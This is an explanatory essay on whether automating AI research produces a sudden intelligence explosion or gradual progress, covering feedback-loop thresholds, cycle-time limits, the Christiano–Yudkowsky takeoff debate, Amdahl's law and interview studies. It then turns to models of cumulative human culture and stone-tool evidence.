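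A loop well above the critical point can go undetected for a long time if progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small improvements. Real observers would find it harder to detect than the observer in this example, because they see only occasional model releases and don't know the starting rate. A value of 1.39 is also not especially close to one, and a loop closer to one would be harder to detect. Li and colleagues prove that no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every degree of acceleration, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none.

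### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter cycles

Even if nobody notices when AI crosses the critical point, progress might later become too fast to miss. An old calculation shows that the speed depends heavily on cycle time.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the cost of computing, which was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that the cost would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and that the halving time would keep falling as the artificial workforce grew. In his equations, the workforce becomes infinite after about 5, 11 or 22 years, depending on how much money goes into new machines. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year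 case.

Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose AI designs faster chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on is four years. An infinite number of doublings fit into that time, so chip speed reaches infinity at the end of year four.

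This works only because the cycles get shorter fast enough. Ord proves that when improvements come in separate steps, capability reaches infinity by a fixed date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The cycle times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

For infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, the cycle time must approach zero fast enough. If the nth cycle takes 2/n years, the first four take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years. This series starts out like Solomonoff's, but the first hundred cycles take over 10 years, the first ten thousand take almost 20, and the total grows without limit. If the nth cycle takes 2/n² years, all of them fit into about 3.3 years.

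The second condition is weak, because improvements can shrink to a half, a third, a quarter of the first one, and so on, and still add up without limit. But huge improvements can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. In Ord's example, a system multiplies its capability, A, by 2^A in every cycle, yet never reaches infinite capability if its nth cycle takes 1/n years. A system that gains only 1/n in its nth cycle does reach it if its cycles shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

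Equations like Jones's don't show this because they treat feedback as instant. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 2, A reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If the same feedback comes once per unit of time, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every step, so a minimum cycle time rules out infinity however strong the feedback is. In the standard models built on the Jones equation, anything faster than exponential runs to infinity. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity is a more realistic default.

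Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a delay to the Jones equation. If an improvement takes three months to deploy, the AI doing the research in any three-month period already existed when the period began. That AI is finite, so the progress it can make in those three months is finite too. If loop gain is above one, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially at a rate of ln r divided by the delay, where r is Eth and Davidson's measure of loop gain. This is the same ceiling as Burtsev's. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every six months. A system that had improved tenfold would reach a hundredfold improvement in about six months and ten-thousandfold six months later. A visible break is therefore still possible, even though a fixed cycle time keeps capability finite.

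### What keeps cycles from shrinking

Ord doubts that cycle times can keep shrinking towards zero, because AI has many feedback loops and some are much slower than others. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, while designing better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their cycle times.

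The Solomonoff example changes a lot if a doubling can never take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, but each later one takes three months. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on they improve 16-fold a year. Ord expects AI progress to go through similar phases. It would be exponential while people do the research, faster than exponential while automation shortens the cycle, exponential again once the cycle stops shrinking, and flat as capability nears some limit. The second exponential phase assumes that each cycle brings the same percentage gain. In Li and colleagues' model, the gains per cycle keep growing, so growth stays faster than exponential even with a fixed delay.

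The time needed to train new models may limit how fast AI progress can accelerate. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from training runs that took about three months at the time. Its central estimate is that without retraining, AI software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the company has to use one doubling to halve the length of the training run instead of making the model more capable. That is only a modest delay, but if one doubling had been enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

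Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation comes as a surprise, while training runs are still long. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, which starts with a 100-day run, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long, typically 16 months instead of 5. The note concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing one. But this conclusion depends on training runs getting shorter without limit, because the model counts an explosion as complete only when capability reaches infinity. By Ord's argument, capability could no longer reach infinity in a finite time once training runs stopped getting shorter, though it could increase a great deal before then.

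Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives a reason to expect a floor on how long AI research takes. Training and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't make any one sequence of computations finish sooner. A million AI researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results, which limits how many of them can be useful at once.

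Faster chips and better ways of organising AI agents would raise this limit. According to Trammell, the outcome depends on how quickly it rises compared with the AI workforce. If it keeps up with the workforce, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies to AI.

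AI progress could still be fast and dangerous without a visible break. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### A visible break on which scale?

Whether a break would be visible also depends on what people are watching. As with Ord's chess programs, the same events might look like a break on one scale and a steady trend on another.

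Growth to infinity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But one measure of a system can go to infinity while another stays finite. If an AI system's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, its mistakes fall from one in every 100 tasks to one in 1,000 and then to one in 10,000. If it ever became perfect, the number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite, while its accuracy would have risen only to 100%.

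Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, partly has this problem. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind in METR's test perfectly, however long they were. It could still be bad at learning from experience or inventing anything new, and its loop gain could be below one.

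The opposite mistake is also possible. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard models might conclude that it was heading for infinity. But it would never get there if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels nobody has reached yet.

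## The view that AI research automation is gradual

Many people who expect AI to transform the world think it will do so through a long series of ordinary improvements. In their view, AI takes over research one task at a time, and each system is somewhat more useful than the last. They can accept that loop gain has a critical value, but they think passing it will make little difference because AI that falls just short will already be doing much of the research.

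### A slightly worse system comes first

The best-known version of this argument is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. He adds that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power. He applies the same reasoning to the feedback loop, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

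Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system usually comes first but argues that it has far less effect. He points out that an hour before the Chicago reactor reached its critical point, the pile of bricks was almost critical and produced hardly any power. He also argues that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions. His favourite example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano attributes that gap to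 evolution not having selected for usefulness.

Yudkowsky also objects that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different behaviour. They do in a reactor, where a thousand trips round the loop at 1.001 make the reaction 2.7 times as strong and take very little time. If each trip round the AI loop took three months, the same growth would take 250 years.

The Bitcoin example is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a feedback loop. A system can have nearly all the necessary parts and still be nearly useless. In AI research, though, Christiano's prediction has held up so far. AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, and the company finds them useful even though they still need a lot of human direction.

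The prediction about world output is less secure. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output on its old trend until very late, whatever AI can do in a laboratory. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online post, adds that smooth progress in AI may hardly affect total output while AI is a small part of the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output then grows by 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and about 430% in the fourth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI's growth rate stayed constant.

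### Many small improvements by many people

The economist Robin Hanson was arguing against a sudden takeoff before Christiano was. For one small project to leave the rest of the world behind, progress would have to be "lumpy", meaning that most of it came in a few big pieces. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson considers this unlikely because innovation is rarely so lumpy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most of the value in tools comes from fairly specialised ones. He expects intelligence, likewise, to be a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, that improves through many small changes.

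If Hanson is right, no single discovery is likely to raise loop gain from well below one to well above it. But many small improvements can still add up to a self-amplifying loop, especially when companies learn from each other. So Hanson's argument is mainly evidence against a sudden jump by one company, and weaker evidence about whether the whole industry speeds up.

Eric Drexler, who has long argued that advanced AI will consist of many separate services, describes today's feedback loop similarly in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Researchers once had to work out by hand the calculus needed to train each new kind of model. Software then automated this, which opened the field to far more people. Better methods of searching for good training settings have often cut the computation needed about tenfold compared with trying every combination. People connect these tools and decide what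 to do with the results, so the improvements accumulate gradually.

Drexler nonetheless thinks AI will eventually automate research comprehensively. He expects little to change when one bottleneck disappears, but he expects a revolution if all of them do.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, a critic Hanson quotes, expected a single general system to outperform a collection of specialised services once someone could build one. Companies now use the same general-purpose model for many different research tasks, which partly supports Shah and weakens the argument from specialised tools. But several companies have such models and still improve them through many separate changes.

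### How the remaining human tasks set the pace

Amdahl's law makes the effect of automating research task by task easy to calculate. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it k times as fast. A project that used to take a year now takes 1 − s years for the human part and s/k years for the AI part. Research therefore goes

1/(1 − s + s/k)

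times as fast as before. If AI does its part instantly, this becomes 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the work AI does | Pace if AI is 10 times as fast | Pace if AI is 100 times as fast | Pace if AI is instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace of research if people still do half the work, which supports the gradual view for the early stages of automation. But the pace rises steeply near full automation. With infinitely fast AI, going from 50% to 51% automation raises the pace from 2 to 2.04 times what it would be without AI, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100 times. The rise is much gentler if AI is only ten times as fast as people, because automating the last tenth of the work then less than doubles the pace.

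It is hard to tell where AI companies are in this table. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's new code, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Neither number measures s, because coding is only part of research and the OpenAI figure includes some work on tasks that nobody would have done by hand. If writing code used to take a third of researchers' time, automating 90% of it makes s only 0.3, and research can go at most 1.4 times as fast.

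Economists have similar models of whole economies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several in which slowly improving tasks, or "weak links", hold back growth even when AI helps produce new ideas. How much they hold it back depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, and the formula above assumes that it can't.

Partial automation could speed up research much more if extra work on automated tasks can partly replace work on the others. For example, a company short of experienced researchers to choose the best experiment might have AI run a hundred experiments instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research with this kind of limited substitution. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily tasks replace one another, automating 90% of them could in principle speed research up by up to about 370-fold,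 compared with 10-fold if no substitution were possible. Reaching that limit would take unlimited AI labour, and companies have a limited number of chips.

### Whether the last tasks hold out

The steep rise at the end also depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. Suppose AI does its tasks instantly and takes over 10% of the work in the first year. It might then take over another ten percentage points every year. Or it might take over a tenth of the remaining work each year, because the remaining tasks are harder.

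| Year | Human share, ten points a year | Pace | Human share, a tenth of the rest a year | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0% | no limit | 35% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0% | no limit | 12% | 8.2 |

In the second case, the pace of research rises by 11% every year, with no break in the trend. Gradualists who reply that the last tasks are the hardest to automate predict something like this.

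The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues for gradual automation in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay, and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that AI agents are good at improving one measurable quantity, such as how well a model predicts text, but leading researchers have to balance many goals at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because a researcher can easily find work for three or four of them, but few people can do so for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem when they manage other agents. People also still decide which projects get computing power.

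*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, another sceptical essay from 2026, considers whether AI could avoid these bottlenecks by doing research differently. It compares this with the Indian drug industry, which got round Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. That took years of trial and institutional change. The essay also suggests that AI may be better at exploiting existing approaches than at inventing new ones. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a job as the limit on how much AI can speed it up.

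In some studies, AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. This kind of judgment, called research taste, is often named as the last task that will need humans. Chan and colleagues cite this work, but they also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They conclude that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

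Even if the last tasks are the hardest, faster research could bring their automation forward. In Tadepalli's model, every 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human share by a fixed percentage, so it never reaches zero. An explosion can happen anyway if two conditions hold:

- The human share shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.
- AI becomes efficient enough, fast enough, for a fixed number of chips to supply a growing workforce.

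Tadepalli expresses the human-share and efficiency conditions as returns, each with a critical value of one. The central estimate is 3.45 for the human-share condition (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency condition (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

This seriously challenges the gradualist reply, because the human tasks in the model never disappear but usually aren't the main obstacle. However, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks, which assumes that tasks are hard for AI because they take people a long time. If choosing a good research direction is hard for some other reason, longer time horizons won't necessarily help, and the human share could shrink much more slowly than estimated. The model also leaves out the computing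 power needed for experiments.

Gradualists also reply that new human tasks keep appearing. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, call this the expanding pie. The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic is a small example. New tasks can greatly reduce how much automation speeds up research. If people still do 10% of the original work, research can go at most ten times as fast. If it also comes to require an equal amount of new human work, the limit falls to five times.

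New human tasks can restrain progress indefinitely only if they appear at least as fast as AI takes over the old ones. They often did with earlier machines, which could do only a few things, so people moved on to the rest. But a general-purpose AI can learn many of the new tasks too. New tasks are therefore a reason to expect the human share of the work to last longer than current trends suggest, but a weaker reason to expect it to last forever.

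### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss what they expected from automating AI R&D. They interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

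Seventeen researchers described a gradual path in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually does research. Their predictions diverged after that point. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. A researcher can doubt that progress will explode and still be very worried, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

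Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the fifteen thought the hard part was checking ideas, since AI can already produce many. One company researcher expected a threshold at about the point where a model can judge its own answers, after which human time would no longer be a major constraint on progress. Another company researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and said that it seemed "much more gradual".

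Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers pointed to their first-hand experience of rapid progress. Some sceptics replied that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate, and some academics admitted that scepticism is part of their own culture.

The counts are a poor guide to how common each view is among AI researchers. The sample was small and not random, and only one in seven of those invited took part. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for some of the comparisons. Participants who used the term "intelligence explosion" or asked what it meant were given a definition in which the process becomes self-sustaining past a certain point, so the interviews were partly about a threshold from the start.

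Forecasters in a separate pilot study also leaned towards gradual progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at only 18%, even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This study, like the interviews, came before most of the automation that AI companies reported in 2026.

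### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

More evidence has not settled the argument, and Toner and colleagues explain why. Their report describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to extremely capable AI or slower progress that levels off earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind:

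- **Explosion:** AI overcomes each bottleneck in turn, and its boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and more.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the improvements compounding.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, while others that it can't do hold back the whole process.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new work for people.

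In all four views, AI takes over a growing share of today's research tasks, so a rise in that share doesn't show which view is right. Each side can also explain evidence that seems to count against it. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people expecting fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, people expecting fast progress see the feedback loop getting stronger. People expecting slow progress can answer that these tasks were unusually easy to define and check, and that AI is just reaching the next obstacle sooner.

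Such a disagreement could last for years, because the two schedules for automating the last tasks still look much alike after five years. By year ten, no human work remains under one schedule, while more than a third remains under the other.

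## When cumulative culture takes off: copying accuracy, invention and the cost of learning

Human technology grew out of a much older feedback loop. People learn what earlier generations worked out, improve some of it and pass it on, which gives the next generation more to build on. The loop produced very little growth for most of prehistory and much more later. Researchers have built several models of how growth could have sped up, and only some contain a threshold.

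*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, explains the usual comparison with a ratchet, which turns forward but doesn't slip back. People tend to keep a useful improvement, so the next one builds on it.

### Why accumulation is a puzzle

Culture in a weaker sense is common among animals. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) cites a review with 97 examples of socially learned differences in how animals find food, in species from baboons to fish. For instance, a young rat comes to like a food after smelling it on another rat's fur, but it could also have discovered that food alone. Boyd and Richerson knew of well-documented accumulation only in human culture, birdsong and perhaps some chimpanzee behaviour. *Cumulative cultural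 evolution and mechanisms for cultural selection in wild bird songs* (2022) later described stepwise improvements in the songs of wild Savannah sparrows, though these are simpler than anything in human culture.

The rarity of cumulative culture is puzzling because it is so useful. It has allowed people with the same kind of brain to live in the Kalahari desert and in the Arctic. Intelligence and social life don't seem to be enough to produce it. Capuchin monkeys are clever, use tools and live in groups, but laboratory evidence suggests they don't learn by watching each other.

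Boyd and Richerson think accumulation requires observational learning, picking up a new behaviour by watching how someone else does it. Animals often influence each other's learning in a weaker way. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up near certain foods but works out for itself how to eat them, so if one monkey finds a better method, the others don't pick it up.

### A capacity that pays only when others have it

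If observational learning is so valuable, natural selection should favour it. Boyd and Richerson built two models to find out when it does.

In the first, animals can acquire a skill that raises their fitness (roughly, how many offspring they leave) by D. Individual learners discover the skill with probability δ. Social learners watch n members of the previous generation and copy the skill if any of them has it. Otherwise, they try to discover it themselves. The capacity for social learning lowers fitness by a fixed amount, K. In each generation, the environment changes with probability γ, which makes the old skill useless.

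Suppose that both kinds of learning take the same effort and that n is 1. A social learner surrounded by individual learners then gains, on average,

δ · (1 − γ) · (1 − δ) · D

The animal that a social learner watches has the skill with probability δ, and the skill is still useful with probability 1 − γ. Copying helps only if the learner would have failed alone, which happens with probability 1 − δ. Social learning can spread when it is rare only if the gain from copying is larger than K.

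Once social learning is common, the skill builds up in the population over many generations, so there are many more skilled animals to copy. The gain is then the expression above divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ. The table shows the size of this effect when the environment changes once in 100 generations on average.

| Chance of discovering the skill alone | Highest cost at which social learning spreads when rare | Highest cost at which it persists when common |
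| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.7% of D | 79% of D |
| 50% | 25% of D | 49% of D |
| 90% | 8.9% of D | 9.9% of D |

The gap is widest for skills that animals rarely discover alone, and these skills matter most for cumulative culture. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5% and the capacity for social learning reduces fitness by 10% of D. By Boyd and Richerson's equations, social learning then takes over if more than 56% of the population already has it and dies out if fewer do.

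The second model lets improvements accumulate across generations. Behaviour varies in how close it is to the ideal, and each individual closes only a small fraction of the remaining distance in its lifetime. If that fraction is 10%, individuals who learn alone never get more than 10% of the way. Perfect imitators get 65% of the way in ten generations and 88% in twenty, because each generation starts where the last one stopped. But the first imitator can copy only what others have learned alone, so it gets almost none of this benefit.

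Boyd and Richerson call this barrier an "adaptive valley". They suggest that observational learning crossed it as a side effect of another adaptation. For example, the ability to understand what others believe and want may have evolved because it helps predict their behaviour, and later made imitation possible.

The barrier depends on how many others a learner can watch. With a 5% chance of discovery, a rare social learner who watches ten animals instead of one has a 40% chance of seeing the skill, and the highest cost at which social learning is still worthwhile rises from 4.7% to 38% of D. *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution* (Denton, Ram and Feldman, 2023) extended the model and found that in an infinitely large population the barrier exists only if learners watch few enough others. The barrier remains when they watch more if the population is finite, or if learners are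 influenced by how common a behaviour is as well as how successful it is. Even when everyone is a social learner, average skill rises less if the population starts without cumulative culture.

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) reports a similar result from a tournament between learning strategies. Strategies that refined existing behaviour generally did poorly where nobody had refined it yet, although some did well by choosing carefully when to refine.

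### When new ideas outpace losses

Other models start with a population that can already learn socially and ask whether its stock of knowledge grows. The ethologist Magnus Enquist and colleagues argued in 2008 that culture grows exponentially only if existing culture helps people create more of it. A simple version of their idea is

dx/dt = c + bx − fx

where x is the number of cultural traits (tools, techniques, ideas), c is the number people invent from scratch in each generation, b is the number of new traits that each existing one leads to, and f is the share that people forget.

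Suppose that in each generation people invent ten traits from scratch and forget 20% of the traits they have. Suppose also that each existing trait leads to an average of b new ones per generation. If b is 0, the number of traits levels off at 50. If b is 0.1, it levels off at 100, and if b is 0.19, at 1,000. If b is 0.21, it never levels off. The critical value is 0.2, where new traits based on old ones exactly replace the forgotten ones.

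Populations just below and just above that value diverge slowly. If both start with no traits, the one with b at 0.19 has 181 after 20 generations and the one with b at 0.21 has 221. After 200 generations, they have about 870 and 6,400.

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) used a simulation to compare the effects of invention and loss. They tested the common view that accumulation depends on *transmission fidelity*, how accurately one individual copies a skill or idea from another. Enquist and colleagues had already found that a small increase in fidelity makes a trait last much longer. For example, if a skill passes down a single line of learners who each copy it correctly 90% of the time, it lasts for nine successful copies on average, compared with 99 if they copy it correctly 99% of the time.

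Each simulated group starts with two of ten possible basic traits. Then one of four things happens, and this repeats 5,000 times:

- The group invents another of the basic traits.
- It combines two of its traits into a new one.
- It modifies a trait and usually keeps the old version too.
- It loses a trait, with useful traits less likely to disappear.

Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these events and ran ten groups for each setting. They used the rate of loss as a stand-in for fidelity, because more accurate copying means fewer lost traits. They combined the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits into one measure of how cumulative the culture was. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in this measure, combination alone 30% and modification alone 10%. Invention from scratch had no significant effect.

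Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events. It accumulated a little at exactly half and far more at 40%. When losses exceeded half, some groups had no culture for part of the time.

The value of one half mostly comes from how the model counts events. Each creative event adds one trait and each loss removes one, so the number of traits can keep growing only if fewer than half of the events are losses. The value isn't an estimate of how accurately any real species must copy, which Lewis and Laland say nobody has measured. When they varied the rates independently, loss was still the most important factor, so their ranking doesn't depend on this way of counting.

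The kind of creativity also matters. Lewis and Laland compared two settings, both with a loss rate of 40%, in which events came faster as the number of traits grew. The number of traits levelled off when combination and modification together made up 30% of events, but grew exponentially when they made up 50%. This is probably because a group soon runs out of basic traits to invent, after which growth depends on whether the group builds on old traits faster than it forgets them, which is the condition in the equation above.

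Experiments give a reason to doubt that cumulative culture always requires accurate copying. Derex notes that people can improve simple tools over generations without copying each step, because they can work out how to make the tool by looking at it. Accurate copying probably matters more when people can't tell from the finished product how it was made.

It is also unclear whether culture becomes more complex as it grows in quantity. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) criticises researchers for treating exponential growth in the number of scientific contributions as evidence of rising complexity. A population could keep adding simple tools without ever making a complicated one.

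### Bursts without a critical value

Long periods of little change followed by sudden growth can happen without a threshold, even though they look like one. Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman showed this in *Evolution in leaps* (2015), using a model in which different kinds of invention happen at very different rates. Occasionally someone makes a major discovery that owes little to existing tools. The discovery makes a set of related tools possible, which people find much faster and can combine with other tools.

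Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major discovery happens every 50 generations on average and that people invent ten related tools within the next two generations. Almost all the new tools then appear in 4% of the time. The record would show long periods of little change broken by bursts, even though the chance of a major discovery stayed the same. Kolodny and colleagues found that the same framework can also produce exponential growth.

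*A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) attributes bursts of improvement to the way people copy. In its model, learners can usually see to some extent how useful a behaviour is, but they are also drawn to popular ones. Improvement tends to be fastest when learners copy behaviours roughly in proportion to how common those behaviours are. If they favour popular behaviours more strongly than that, usefulness improves in sudden spikes. A plausible reason is that a better method has trouble spreading while it is rare but takes over quickly once enough people use it.

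### Ceilings on accumulation

Accumulation can also slow down as culture becomes harder to pass on. *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2016) combines a model of copying errors with Joseph Henrich's model of how larger populations maintain more complex skills. In the combined model, a learner has to copy every component of a skill correctly. If the chance of copying each component correctly is *q*, the chance of copying all *a* components is *q^a*. With *q* at 95%, a learner has a 60% chance of correctly copying a skill with ten components but only an 8% chance with 50.

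In the combined model, copying errors reduce a skill's complexity by q^(−a) − 1 on average. Learners try to copy the most skilled people, and some happen to do better than them, which increases complexity. Accumulation stops when the two effects balance.

If the upward push is two components per generation (an invented figure), the ceiling is about 21 components when q is 95% and about 109 when q is 99%. Doubling the upward push with q at 95% raises the ceiling only to 31. More accurate copying therefore raises the ceiling much more than better selection or more learners. In the simulations, adding people to a group helped a lot up to about ten members and very little beyond 25.

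The ceiling rises smoothly with fidelity and disappears only when copying is perfect. But culture can improve copying, for example through teaching, institutions and ways of storing information outside people's heads. Andersson and Törnberg suggest that this could make accumulation open-ended. By their formula, the ceiling would disappear if each 1% rise in complexity reduced the rate of copying errors by more than 1%, a condition much like a loop gain above one. Their simulations keep the typical level of fidelity fixed, so they don't show whether human culture ever met this condition.

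Alex Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) describes a limit on how much knowledge a society can accumulate, even if nobody makes copying mistakes. As knowledge grows, each generation spends longer learning it and has less time to add to it.

Suppose people have 40 years for learning and inventing, and learning everything already known takes ten of them. If each generation adds knowledge that takes a fifth of its remaining time to learn, the learning time rises from 10 years to 16, then to 20.8 and 24.6. Growth slows gradually as the learning time approaches 40 years, which it never reaches, and the process has no critical value. Inventions that make learning faster raise the limit on total knowledge. If everything took half as long to learn, people could learn twice as much in the same 40 years.

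However, easy copying may also hinder accumulation. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) describes how people who copy an invention avoid the effort of making it, so fewer people have a reason to invent. Inventors may also respond by keeping their knowledge secret, which prevents others from building on it. The paper uses models to explore whether helping relatives, choosing partners or competition between groups can overcome these problems.

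### Which of these models have a threshold?

The models fall into three groups.

| Type of onset | Model | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction of growth changes at a critical value | Enquist and colleagues | Culture levels off if losses outpace the new traits that old ones lead to, and otherwise keeps growing |
| The direction of growth changes at a critical value | Lewis and Laland | Culture accumulates only if the group gains traits faster than it loses them |
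| Two stable states with a tipping point | Boyd and Richerson | Social learning dies out when rare but persists when common |
| No threshold | Kolodny and colleagues | Rare discoveries set off bursts |
| No threshold | Andersson and Törnberg, with fidelity fixed | Complexity stops at a ceiling that rises smoothly with fidelity |
| No threshold | Mesoudi | Growth slows as learning takes up more time |

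In a model with two stable states, unlike the others, social learning can persist after conditions change back. If individuals have a 5% chance of discovering the skill alone, social learning first spreads when its cost falls below 4.7% of D, but once it has taken over, it persists until the cost rises to 79% of D. In Enquist and colleagues' model, if forgetting starts to outpace new ideas again, the stock of ideas shrinks to the level it would have had without the earlier growth.

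A tipping point need not cause a sudden change in the archaeological record. In Boyd and Richerson's second model, social learners still need many generations to build up better behaviour, so their tools would improve slowly at first. Kolodny and colleagues' model, in contrast, produces sudden changes without a tipping point. We therefore can't tell which model is right from the shape of the record alone.

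### What stone tools show about the onset

Stone tools are the best evidence because they survive for millions of years and people have used them for much the same purposes throughout. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, measured complexity by breaking toolmaking into 33 possible steps, such as rotating the stone, striking it with a hard hammer or treating it with heat. They read published descriptions of ancient tools and recorded which steps the makers used.

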